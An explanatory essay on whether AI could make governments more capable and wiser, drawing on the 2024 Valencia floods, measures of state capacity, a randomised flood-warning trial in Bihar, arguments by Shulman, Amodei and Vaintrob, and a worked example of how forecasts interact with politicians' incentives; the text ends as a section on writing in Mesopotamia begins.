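# Could AI make governments wiser and more capable? The argument and the evidence from earlier technologies

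## What state capacity is and what AI is supposed to add

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. A state that collects the income tax it levies, or gets people to leave when it orders an evacuation, has more of it than a state whose orders nobody follows. Political scientists and economists use the idea to explain differences between countries in growth, civil conflict and the survival of democracy. As artificial intelligence has taken on clerical and analytical work, some writers have begun to ask whether it could make states more capable, and perhaps wiser.

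In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob (2025) wrote that advanced AI could unlock "an era of enlightened and competent government action", but warned that the US federal government was adopting the technology too slowly to get there. Competence and enlightenment are separate qualities, since a government can do what it sets out to do without having sensible aims. Many governments have carried out bad ideas very efficiently.

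### Knowing, deciding and carrying out

A new technology might improve what a government knows, what it decides, or what it manages to carry out, but improving one does not necessarily improve the others. A flood warning, for example, helps only if people receive it, believe it and act on it.

On 29 October 2024 torrential rain caused flash floods in the Spanish province of Valencia. *Dos años de la dana que segó la vida de 233 personas* (Benlloch, 2026) reports that the storm killed 233 people. The government had a forecast two days earlier, when the national weather agency put the chance of torrential rain at 70%, according to the ABC News article *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them*. On the day of the floods, the agency raised its warning to red at 7:36 am. Yet the regional emergency committee did not meet until 5 pm, and its alert did not reach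 mobile phones until 8:11 pm. Benlloch writes that most of the victims were dead by then.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the case, concluded in April 2026 that officials could have sent an alert at about 17:20. According to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026), she held that the system was working, needed no permission from Madrid and took two and a half minutes to validate the message. She attributed the delay partly to informal questions to the government's lawyers and a discussion of spelling, including whether "València" should keep its accent. The people concerned say the changes of wording took only minutes, and no trial has yet tested the judge's account. Either way, a more accurate forecast would have helped little, because the committee had not met.

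The failure in Valencia was largely one of decision quality, meaning how well a government's choices serve its stated aims, given what could have been known at the time. A terrible outcome does not prove a bad decision, and officials cannot tell from a red warning for a province which ravine will overflow, or when. A fairer test is what others did with the same public forecast. Valencia University told its staff the day before not to come to work, and several town halls closed public buildings and told people to stay at home, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Plus. Closing a campus is less disruptive than confining a province, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that cautious decisions were possible.

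Governments also have to carry out their decisions. Telecinco's *La gestión de la DANA Adam demuestra que algo hemos aprendido* (2026) points out that the 2024 alert was the first the Valencian region had sent to phones in this way, so few people knew what the noise meant. According to laSexta's *Más prevención, avisos ES-Alert y un president en el CECOPI* (2026), officials also did not advise people that day to avoid flood zones or climb to an upper floor.

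Elsewhere, warnings may not reach the people who need them. In Bangladesh the national forecasting centre sends bulletins on the major rivers to district offices, but no forecast made for the haor, the country's low-lying wetlands, goes directly to the farmers there. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026), a paper proposing a machine-learning warning system for the area, cites evidence that whether a warning saves crops depends more on delivery and trust than on the model's accuracy.

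### Records, and the people who keep them

Information capacity is a state's ability to collect, store and process information about its people and territory. Sweden acquired it early, taking a national census in 1749 from parish registers of births, deaths and marriages. In 1756 it set up an office, the Tabellverket, to compile the figures. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016), in *The Lay of the Land*, note that the government at first kept the results secret for fear that foreign powers would learn how few Swedes there were.

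Legibility, a closely related term that the political scientist James Scott brought into use in 1998, is the degree to which people, land and activity are recorded in a form officials can read and act on. An emergency office with a list of ground-floor residents who cannot manage stairs can send someone to their doors instead of only broadcasting a warning. Being recorded also makes people easier to tax or conscript, yet they sometimes seek it. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, an essay on how historians and political scientists use the concept, describes a study of Colombia by Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer, who found that coverage of the cadaster, the official land register, rose sharply when conservative landowners feared expropriation. They accepted the risk of taxes in exchange for proof of what they owned.

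The principal-agent problem is the difficulty a superior has in getting a subordinate to act as wished when the subordinate knows more and wants something else. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), who writes on government technology at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the US law on federal information security. Congress meant software teams to choose the safeguards that suited their project from a list of about three hundred. But every launch needs signatures from several layers of managers, who mostly cannot judge the choice, and from compliance officers, who expect to be blamed for omitted safeguards but not for delays. So teams routinely implement all three hundred, run short of time for testing, and ship software that is later and less secure. Pahlka argues from cases like this one and not from measurement, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

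The same problem can also make the information itself less reliable. In the American South after the Civil War, Broadstreet reports, census enumerators did a poorer job of recording the ages of white people in counties with larger Black populations. A technology that lets a superior see more narrows the gap in knowledge, but it does not change what the subordinate wants or what the superior is willing to do about it.

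### Competence and far-sightedness

In October 2026 another severe storm, Adam, struck the same coast. By then the state had become better at warning people. The regional government sent its first alert on Saturday afternoon, a day before the rain began, and later ordered about 850,000 people in 145 municipalities to stay at home. *Storm Adam leaves five dead and 1,000 rescued across Mediterranean coast* (Mendoza, Bosch et al., 2026) reports five deaths from Barcelona to Málaga.

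Spain had not done much to reduce its need for flood warnings. RTVE's *¿Vivimos en una "sociedad Es-Alert"?* (2026) reports that building in flood zones continues. A 2015 land law restricts it but does not affect houses that were already there, and Telecinco notes that moving those households out is not on the political agenda.

Everyone concerned knows where the water goes, so ignorance does not explain this. A mayor who buys out a street of houses beside a ravine spends the money and angers the residents now. The flood that would have drowned them may come in thirty years, in someone else's term, and politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. Blame is also easier to assign for a late alert than for houses in the path of the water. Carlos Mazón, then the region's president, reached the emergency committee at 20:27 after a five-hour lunch, and announced his resignation a year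 later. The two people under criminal investigation are the former regional minister who handled the emergency and her deputy. Responsibility for the houses lies with many officials over several decades, most of them long out of office. The Spanish Congress could not finish its inquiry into the flood because the government called an early election.

The cost still comes later. Benlloch puts the material damage of the 2024 flood at €13 billion, and the national and regional governments say they have spent about as much on rebuilding. So far-sightedness depends on who pays and when, and a very competent government can lack it. Vaintrob briefly acknowledges this, naming poor judgement, selfish choices and "myopic incentives" as things that matter besides the use of AI. An AI adviser (a system that a leader, official or voter consults about what is true or what to do) could work out for the mayor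 what the next flood will cost, but it is much less certain that the figure would persuade him to act.

### How scholars measure capacity

People often complain that the concept of state capacity is too loose. Broadstreet's essay opens with one such complaint, from the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who suggested on Twitter that it was. In the exchange that followed, the political scientist Ben Ansell remarked that scholars do not apply the term uniformly. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, cite a review that found at least seven kinds of state capacity in use, and then add several more. Lindvall and Teorell (2017), in *State Capacity as Power*, object that researchers often reason in a circle, calling a state capable because it has achieved some good result, such as growth or peace, and then using its capacity to explain that result.

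They address this by defining capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. If two governments adopt the same policy for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to achieve it. Brambor and colleagues point out that nobody can observe this causal effect directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. Scholars can only estimate it or measure the resources that should strengthen it.

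Researchers most often measure state capacity by taxation, usually the share of national income that the state collects. To tax people, a government has to find them, keep records on them, trust its collectors and punish evaders, so a high share implies considerable administrative capacity. A low share is weaker evidence of incapacity, because voters may prefer low taxes. Hanson and Sigman warn against confusing a decision not to use power with an inability to use it, and they cite Francis Fukuyama's description of the United States as a state that does relatively few things but enforces its laws strongly within those limits.

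Census quality is another measure of state capacity. Where enumerators are careless, or people do not know their birth year, recorded ages bunch at numbers ending in zero or five. The size of this bunching ("age-heaping") gives researchers a simple score they can compare across places and decades. The score partly reflects the population's schooling. It also measures only a state's ability to find things out, and Valencia suggests that this ability may make little difference on its own.

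Other researchers count officials or offices in each district, as Francisco Garfias did for Mexico after its revolution. This measures the state's physical reach but counts an idle office the same as a busy one. Measures of service delivery, such as vaccinations or identity cards, come closest to what citizens care about. They are also the most circular, and they don't distinguish a government that never made vaccination a priority from one that tried and failed.

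Hanson and Sigman combine many indicators in a statistical model that treats capacity as a hidden quantity behind them all, which gives yearly estimates for most countries from 1960 to 2015. Brambor and colleagues had criticised an earlier version for including outcomes such as tax evasion. Their own index uses only three dated facts (whether a country had a proper census, a statistical agency and a published yearbook), and they admit that it does little to distinguish countries after 1970, when nearly all of them had all three. Hanson and Sigman's measure is therefore broad but somewhat circular, while Brambor and colleagues' index avoids the circularity by measuring much less. The concept is still useful if "capacity" keeps its plain definition and does not come to mean everything good about a government.

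### What trials and natural experiments can establish

The drop from 233 deaths in the 2024 storm to five in the 2026 storm is weak evidence that early alerts work, because the comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed. According to laSexta, the rainfall was about as heavy in both storms, but in 2024 it fell inland and burst out of riverbeds and ravines, while in 2026 it fell close to the sea. People also remembered the earlier storm.

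A randomised trial removes that difficulty by letting chance decide who gets the new tool. If the draw is large enough, the two groups will be alike on average in wealth, terrain, literacy and everything else, measured or not, so a later difference between them can be put down to the tool. Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered such a trial in the Indian state of Bihar. A computer drew 160 of 319 panchayats (local councils covering two to five villages each). Google's forecasting system sent flood alerts to Android phones in all 319, and in the 160 drawn, trained volunteers also passed on the alerts by loudspeaker, telephone and door-to-door visits. The volunteers mattered because a 2019 survey had found that only about one person in five in flood-hit villages used a smartphone (J-PAL, *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster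 Preparedness in India*).

Early results show gains at each stage, from receiving a flood warning to acting on it. IDinsight, which ran the closing survey for the 2023 season, reports in *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes* (2025) that households with volunteers were 71% more likely to receive any alert that season and 91% more likely to say they trusted the alerts completely. They also spent about a third less on treating illness. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that in the 2022 season, inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective steps before a flood.

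Because both groups had the phone alerts, the trial measures what the volunteers added, not the value of the forecast alone. The spending figures come from what families told interviewers. Some of the comparison group probably heard the volunteers' warnings through people in other villages, which would make the measured effect too small. A charity ran the volunteers, with money from Google's philanthropic arm. A state government with its own staff and principal-agent problems might do worse.

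Researchers can't run a randomized trial of a large or long-past change, such as the arrival of the telegraph, so they look for a natural experiment, an accident of timing or place that gave a technology to some people and not to similar others. Suppose a faulty mast left one bank of a river without phone alerts for a season while the other bank had them. If the two banks had similar houses and had suffered similarly in earlier floods, the difference in losses that season would be a fair estimate of the alerts' effect. This works only if the outage was really an accident. If the phone company had neglected that bank because it was poor, the comparison would also measure the effect of poverty. Researchers can check that the two sides looked alike beforehand, but they can never fully rule out a hidden difference, so a natural experiment is usually less persuasive than a randomized trial.

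Studies of whether information technology improves governments use both these designs and looser ones. The evidence on writing, railways and the telegraph comes from statistical histories, and the evidence on tabulating machines and planning computers comes from case histories. Researchers have run field trials of digital payments, tax tools and the electronic monitoring of staff. They have also compared officials' decisions with predictive algorithms, which score cases such as tax returns or defendants by the estimated chance of some outcome. Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise and answer questions. The evidence on them includes their first deployments in government offices. The newest experiments test AI forecasts and advice.

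## The argument that AI would make governments decide better

Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, gave one of the most detailed versions of the argument in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. His premise was that governing is largely mental work. Journalists, scientists, officials, politicians and voters all gather facts and try to predict what will follow from them, and cheap AI should change that kind of work the most. He had in mind systems far better than those of 2024, able to forecast more accurately than any person and open enough for outsiders to check their honesty. As an example, he went through the COVID-19 pandemic from beginning to end and described what a trusted AI adviser would have changed at each stage.

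### The pandemic with a better adviser

Shulman began with preparation before the first case. Influenza had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, two other coronaviruses (SARS and MERS) had caused recent outbreaks, and specialists often named a coronavirus as the likely cause of the next pandemic. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a disaster of that size has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any year, it costs $100 billion a year on average, and he thinks spending roughly that much would have been justified. A decade of that spending could have paid for a worldwide network of sensors, and hospitals in Wuhan might have identified the new virus when the first patients came in.

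Local officials there may instead have tried to delay passing bad news to their superiors, since a panic could have hurt their careers. Shulman imagines AI advisers for both the leaders in Beijing and the local officials in Wuhan. The leaders' system would read the local newspapers and the muddled reports from below, and estimate how likely the outbreak was to get out of control, cost trillions and damage the party. A local official would get advice on what to do given the country's aims. He could follow that advice and cite it if anyone complained.

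In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a faulty test and meanwhile kept everyone else from testing. Health departments could barely track the virus while contact tracing might still have contained it. Shulman argues that an adviser the White House trusted could have shown the president how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election, giving him a reason to overrule the agency.

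Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before the trials had finished, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks spending ten times as much would have been worth it. European governments haggled over the price and got fewer early doses, which by his estimate cost them $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He thinks politicians were cautious because they would be blamed for buying a useless vaccine, while nobody in particular would be blamed for a lockdown that lasted two months too long. If everyone knew that a trusted AI had recommended the purchase, refusing it would become politically riskier than making it.

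Testing the vaccines also took time. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, and Shulman believes such trials could have brought vaccines forward by months. The obstacles were often petty, such as arguments over which version of the virus to give people, or a regulator's committee that stopped work for the weekend with a decision pending. The president badly wanted a vaccine before the election, and an AI adviser could have given him a list of these obstacles and the change of rule or staff that would remove each one.

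Shulman's story relies a good deal on hindsight. He knows that the vaccines worked, whereas an honest adviser in the spring of 2020 could have offered only a probability. Part of his claim still holds, because a month of lockdown costs so much more than the vaccines that buying several unproven ones makes sense even at quite modest odds. The period before the pandemic is a bigger problem for his argument, because specialists had warned of a pandemic for years and governments still did not spend the money.

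### How the advice is supposed to work

The argument relies on several mechanisms, each with a different assumption. Better forecasting requires only that AI systems predict events more accurately than the people governments now consult. Shulman described how developers could train for it. They can ask a model whose training data stop in 2021 to predict events in 2022, score its answers, and reward the methods that scored well. This approach is limited because there is only one history. Correcting a model for missing the 2008 recession also teaches it something about unemployment in 2009, so developers can no longer use 2009 unemployment as a fair test. The early attempts Shulman knew of forecast poorly, and researchers have since compared newer models with human forecasters.

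A separate hope is that AI would give leaders undistorted information. For this to happen, AI must be able to make sense of thousands of local reports, which is no longer far-fetched, and subordinates must be unable to doctor what it reads.

Shulman also expects AI to supply expert labour for carrying out orders. In 2020 a president who wanted a faster vaccine did not understand the technology and could not find enough loyal experts to put one at every point where the process might stall. With AI he would not have run short of them. This would directly address the principal-agent problem by replacing the subordinate or placing an expert beside him, but it would work equally well for a leader with a terrible plan.

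Officials would also gain cover from blame if the advice were public and widely trusted. That may not be enough, since officials in Valencia could already point to a public red alert and still acted late. But the red alert forecast heavy rain and did not recommend that officials send an alert of their own. Shulman's adviser would make that recommendation, and an official who ignored it would find the delay much harder to explain.

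Finally, AI could help voters assign credit and blame more accurately. Shulman notes that leaders mostly don't cause hurricanes, and that voters would do better if they could separate the damage done by a storm from the damage done by a poor response. He imagines a voter asking an AI adviser which party would leave her better off in four years. If even 5% of voters switched sides because of the answer, he thinks the effect on politicians would be enormous. The 5% figure is a guess, but many elections are decided by smaller margins.

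AI advice can shield politicians from blame and inform voters only if rival parties trust the same advice. Shulman proposes that each side train or audit its own model. Left-wing and right-wing computer scientists would each train a model to predict accurately, then use interpretability techniques (methods for examining the inside of a neural network) to distinguish what the model represents as true from what it has learned people like to hear. If models from hostile camps then gave the same answers, much as geologists of every religion agree on the age of the dinosaurs, a bystander would have good reason to believe them. Interpretability techniques cannot yet make this distinction reliably.

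Dario Amodei proposes another mechanism, consistency, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that sells to governments among others. He points out that laws rely on phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which ordinary software cannot apply and judges apply with varying amounts of bias. AI might apply them the same way every time. He suggests using it to help judges, not replace them. But a biased model would carry the same bias into every courtroom, and Amodei relies on researchers being able to search the model for bias, which they cannot do with a judge.

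Amodei also suggests that a well-informed AI could get each person everything the law entitles them to and explain the rules. This would help people even if the agency handling their claims worked as badly as before, at least until the extra claims overwhelmed it. He also thinks that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Human planners there relied on a few policies, such as promoting exports, and did not try to run the whole economy. Amodei describes his ideas about government as vague and possibly utopian, and he has much less confidence in them than in his predictions for medicine.

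### The danger of adopting late

Vaintrob relies less on how wise the advice would be. She worries that companies and other groups will have powerful AI whether or not the government does, and that a government without it will fall behind the people it is supposed to supervise. When she wrote in 2025, private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public employers' to involve AI. Within the US federal government, the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of the value of AI contracts. She attributed the government's lag to too few technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, and officials who gain little if an experiment succeeds but suffer if it fails. She expected the gap to widen, because an organisation that uses AI well gains money and experience that make the next use easier.

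A regulator that lagged behind could not keep track of what AI companies were doing. An agency without its own experts would also have to trust its suppliers' claims about the quality of their products. Power might also shift within the government. A department that uses AI can handle more work, so it takes on more, and other departments come to depend on its systems without knowing who shaped them or how.

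She thinks waiting also makes adoption more dangerous. Pressure to automate builds until a hack, a scandal or a new administration sets off a rush, and agencies then skimp on security and testing. By then the systems will be more capable and more likely to act on their own. Perhaps only a few companies will sell them, which would leave the government with little room to bargain. An agency that starts early can build expertise and safeguards while the stakes are lower.

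The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk, is one example of haste. It introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and, according to *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), intended to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Unlike in Vaintrob's scenario, no crisis had caught a slow government unprepared. But high expectations of AI gave at least one person close to the project a reason to rush, by the account of the political scientist Henry Farrell. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell recalls suggesting to this person that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would harm the country. The person replied, in his paraphrase, "so what?", since artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) would arrive by late 2026.

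Federal adoption of AI has sped up since Vaintrob wrote, but it remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The report draws on agencies' lists of AI uses, jobs data and interviews with government technologists. Its findings fit Vaintrob's prediction of uneven power inside the government better than her prediction of general backwardness.

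Vaintrob's argument is persuasive about timing but weaker on oversight. A government may be able to regulate a company but not want to. It may be even less willing once its offices run on that company's models, because a dispute could disrupt its own work. She counts growing reliance on AI companies among the risks of adoption, and suggests looking for ways to separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

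### Knowing the answer and acting on it

One of Wiblin's objections to Shulman was that thinking alone can't answer some social questions, such as how closing schools will affect children, and that even a very clever adviser would have to wait until schools were closed to find out. Shulman answered that some people already predict social events better than others, so prediction must be a skill that can be improved. He added that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did two hundred years ago, and got there with a tiny fraction of the mental effort that AI would supply. An adviser doesn't need certainty either. When the honest estimate is 70%, partisans tend to behave as though it were 100% or 0%, and a government that used the 70% estimate would choose better.

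That is a good answer to anyone who thinks politics is all opinion, but it does not cover many of the questions that ministers ask. Forecasters prove their skill on questions whose answers become known, such as who will win an election. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the schools had stayed open, so without running trials, neither the minister nor the model's developers can find out whether an adviser is good at such questions. Some things can also be predicted only a short way ahead. Amodei notes that in a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.

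People may also ignore good advice, or distrust the machine that gives it. Shulman replies that leaders matter most and have reason to listen, and that they would not have to convince the whole public. They can consult AI that their own allies built or audited, and many of them lose office if their policies fail. This reply supports the claim that AI would give leaders better forecasts, but not the claim that it would protect them from blame. A president's private AI adviser cannot protect him from voters who have never heard its advice or who distrust the people who built it. That protection would depend on rival models agreeing in public. Shulman concedes that many people follow politics for the pleasure of hearing that their side is right, and that some would choose an AI that protected their beliefs, so long as nobody described it to them that way. His best guess is that honest AI will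 win anyway, as science did, because people can see that it works. But science took generations to win that trust, much longer than the perhaps four years a minister has in office.

Politics is also a contest for power, and both sides would have AI advisers. Wiblin suggested that in 2020 the Democrats might have asked theirs how to slow the vaccine down until after the election. Shulman thought most of the public would find such a plan horrible. He also thought it could succeed only if voters blamed the wrong people, and that voters' own AI would help them avoid that mistake. His reply therefore depends on voters being better informed, the part of the scheme for which he offers the least evidence.

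The argument also assumes that everyone has a comparable adviser. In *AGI and the division of powers within government* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked who would get to use a system that was expensive or legally restricted for security reasons. If any member of Congress can consult it, incumbents gain an advantage over challengers. If the president can claim it as a kind of weapon, he might keep his rival from using it. Cowen also wondered whether a British party in a fragile coalition could demand equal access, and whether people would found small parties just to get access. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei has a similar fear about a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist that advises a government on diplomacy, war and economic policy. He wants democracies to have good strategies against autocracies, but worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful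 of people could use such tools without anyone else's cooperation.

This worry weakens the argument about expert labour most. *AI and Civil Service Purges* describes the civil service as ballast, because a new president's orders often have no real effect until they change what thousands of employees do. Shulman sees this as delay, and in the case of the COVID tests it was. But the same slowness hinders bad orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that, as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful one. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell separates two projects that sound alike. One uses AI to make officials obey the people at the top. The other gives officials more freedom to do what is plainly sensible, and better ways to hear from the public and pass what they learn upwards. Pahlka's software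 teams, with their three hundred safeguards, need more freedom, and perfect obedience would not help them.

### Whether governments run on information

Some critics doubt that large organisations run on accurate information. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had plenty of reports that the war in Vietnam was going badly. They carried on because accepting the reports would have meant giving up the policy and the assumptions behind it. An AI adviser, with no career to protect, might have put the case more bluntly than a general could. That would have had some value, but the presidents could have ignored it too.

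*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives a reason for such failures beyond stubbornness. Bureaucracies pursue several aims that can't be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created jobs, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. The War Production Board later weighed the needs of the war against those of civilians. A computer program can maximise a number, but it has no objective way to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. Officials at every level make these trade-offs as they go, and revise the aims when they turn out to conflict. The political scientist Charles Lindblom suspected in 1965 that most coordination in a bureaucracy comes from officials adjusting to one another, and only a small part from central orders.

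Farrell and Shalizi contrast this with a prediction by Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's plan for AI. Ball wrote in 2025 that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents answer in unison "how high?", whereas now each layer of managers distorts the message a little. They think some of that distortion is useful, because it includes the work of finding out that an order makes no sense in Nebraska. Their objection would apply even to far better models, which would still need someone to tell them what to give up. It is stronger against AI officials than against AI advisers, since an adviser can estimate what each choice would mean giving up and let the minister decide.

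Advisers are more vulnerable to false reports. China's central leaders judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the statistics. Some also used force to discourage people from complaining to Beijing. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to manipulate AI-written assessments too, if leaders come to rely on them to judge subordinates. An official who wants to look good can have his staff write the documents that the AI will read.

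Shulman could answer that his adviser would read everything else as well, and that it is much harder to fake newspapers, hospital records and the price of rice all at once. This is probably right where newspapers are free, but it is least true in the kind of state where his story begins, because a government that punishes complaints destroys the evidence its adviser would need. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might strengthen the centre against its officials, but they think the result will depend on who has access to the system and who controls its sources.

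### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument against running things from the centre in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place, and it is scattered among many people. A district nurse, for example, knows which families will not open the door to a stranger. Hayek was arguing against economic planning, and he denied that a country could solve its economic problem by sending all this knowledge to a central board, as Soviet planners later hoped to do with computers. A board has to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

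James Scott extended the point to states in general in 1998, arguing that officials can govern only what they have simplified into categories, and that these categories can reshape the society they describe or provoke resistance. Farrell and Shalizi retell a commercial example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators then blended good wheat with poor until the mixture just qualified for the better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers knew someone was cheating them but struggled to explain how, because the grading system looked like a technical matter.

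Language models might change this, because they can work with descriptions as well as numbers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning know-how that people once carried in their heads into something they can hand over, and by letting the centre process far more of it. If so, firms should grow larger, industries should become more concentrated, and local managers should lose autonomy. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, but it concerns companies, and they add that choices and conditions can still favour decentralisation. Goldfarb, in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that the model rightly draws attention to the possibility of centralised power. The economist Daron Acemoglu took the opposite side in *Would AI Enabled Communism Work* (Khaleej Times, 2023).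 He recalled that the knowledge Hayek meant is of a kind that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", so even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it.

Amodei, too, suspects that an economy is too chaotic for anyone to manage from the centre, though he reports Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already understand their customers better than any decentralised process could. Even if an AI could plan an economy, he does not think governments should let it.

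The disagreement is easier to judge if we separate written knowledge from unwritten knowledge. Governments hold a great deal of written knowledge, but it is scattered. Papers in a Nebraska field office might matter a great deal when read alongside statistics from Florida, but no official will ever read both. Farrell and Shalizi, who are otherwise sceptical, think that language models can go a remarkable way towards connecting such pieces. They also expect real gains from more routine work, such as translating one official jargon into another, which the models do well. The American armed services, for example, use so many different terms that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise them.

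By contrast, what the nurse knows about her families reaches the centre only if she records it, and she may have good reasons not to, such as lack of time or a wish to keep the families' trust. Joining up records also does little to help officials notice what is rare. Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, argued in 2024 that AI is good at grouping what thousands of people wrote to a government consultation but bad at noticing the one letter that reports a problem nobody had thought of. Newer models may do better, and anyone could test them on old consultations.

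However, a government doesn't have to use AI at the centre. In Shulman's story, there is an AI adviser in Wuhan as well as one in Beijing. A nurse who could consult the whole ministry's records would combine them with knowledge of her own that she never has to write down. Most of Hayek's objection doesn't apply to this version of the argument, which requires the ministry to let her decide.

### What a forecast is worth to a minister

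Much of this dispute concerns how far better information can make up for bad incentives. An example with invented numbers gives a rough answer. Suppose a disaster has an 8% chance of happening in a given year and would cost the country 100. A precaution costs 10 and prevents the disaster completely, but only for that year. Without a forecast, it is sensible to do nothing, because the expected loss is 0.08 × 100 = 8, which is less than the cost of the precaution.

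Suppose the government also has a forecaster who raises the alarm before 75% of disasters and in 10% of the years when no disaster is coming. True alarms come in 6% of years (0.08 × 0.75) and false ones in 9.2% (0.92 × 0.10), for a total of 15.2%. After an alarm, the chance of a disaster is therefore 6 in 15.2, or about 39%. Doing nothing would then cost about 39 on average, so a government that counts the whole country's losses pays the 10 for precautions. Its average yearly cost is 1.5 for precautions (0.152 × 10) plus 2 for the disasters the forecaster misses (0.02 × 100). That is about 3.5 instead of 8, so the forecast is worth about 4.5 a year.

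Suppose the minister who makes the decision bears all of the precaution's cost, since everyone sees the closed roads and the bill, but only a fifth of the disaster's, since he can blame nature or his predecessor. After an alarm he compares 10 with 0.39 × 20, which is 7.9, and does nothing. He also does nothing when there is no alarm, so the forecast never changes his decision. It is therefore worthless, and the country's expected loss is still 8. With a perfect forecast, he compares 10 with 20 when a disaster is coming, so he acts, and the country's expected loss falls to 0.8.

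In general he acts when his share of the loss is greater than C ÷ (q × L), where C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss from the disaster, and q is the chance of a disaster after an alarm. The threshold is 10 ÷ 39.5, or about 25%, for the forecaster above and 10% for a perfect one.

| Disasters caught | False alarms | Chance of disaster after an alarm | Country's expected loss if the minister heeds alarms | Share of the loss above which he heeds them |
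|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 39% | 3.5 | 25.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 47% | 1.7 | 21.5% |
| 75% | 5% | 57% | 3.1 | 17.7% |
| 100% | none | 100% | 0.8 | 10% |

In the middle rows, a forecaster who never misses a disaster but gives false alarms 10% of the time would save the country more than one who misses a quarter of disasters and gives half as many false alarms. Yet the minister with a one-fifth share ignores the first forecaster and acts on the second's warnings. A forecaster trying to persuade a reluctant politician does better to cut false alarms than to catch every disaster.

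Shulman's public adviser would affect the minister's share of the blame as well as the forecast. If ignoring a well-known alarm raises that share from 20% to 30%, he loses 10 by taking the precaution and an expected 11.8 by doing nothing, so he takes it, although the forecast is no better than before. Voters may also punish him for false alarms, however, and about 61% of this forecaster's alarms are false. If the ridicule from each one adds 5 to his loss, his average loss from acting rises to 13, and he goes back to doing nothing. Because the precaution works completely, voters see a bill and no disaster whether the alarm was true or false, so a trusted source that could tell them which it was would help him a lot.

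If his share is below 10%, even a perfectly accurate forecast will not persuade him to act. A mayor who expects the flood in thirty years is probably in that position, and so is a government asked to spend billions preparing for a pandemic that may arrive under its successors. Having someone else pay part of the cost could help. If a national fund paid half the cost of the precaution, every threshold in the table would halve.

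## Statistical studies of writing, railways and the telegraph

Rulers have long tried to get honest reports and obedient service from distant officials, and several inventions made this easier. Writing let temples keep accounts too long to memorize, railways cut an inspector's journey by about half, and the telegraph could carry news of a failed harvest faster than any courier. In recent years, economists and political scientists have used old records to estimate how some of these inventions affected the governments that had them.

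The main difficulty for these studies is that governments chose whether to adopt the inventions. A state that already had clerks, money and obedient provinces found it easier to build a telegraph line, so even if states with telegraphs were stronger, that would not prove that telegraphs strengthened them. Comparing whole countries rarely solves this problem. The index by Brambor and colleagues can be used to date a country's first proper census, but a state that managed a census was already fairly capable, as Sweden was with its parish registers. A common cause is also possible, such as a war that forced a government to count its people and tax them more heavily in the same decade. The more convincing studies follow many places within one country or region over time and use natural experiments.

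### Writing in Mesopotamia

Writing is the oldest case and has the thinnest evidence. *Writing and the State*, by Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, compares 32 polities (mostly self-governing cities) in Mesopotamia and western Iran at fifty-year intervals between 3500 and 2900 BCE. Writing appeared in about 3300 BCE at Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq.

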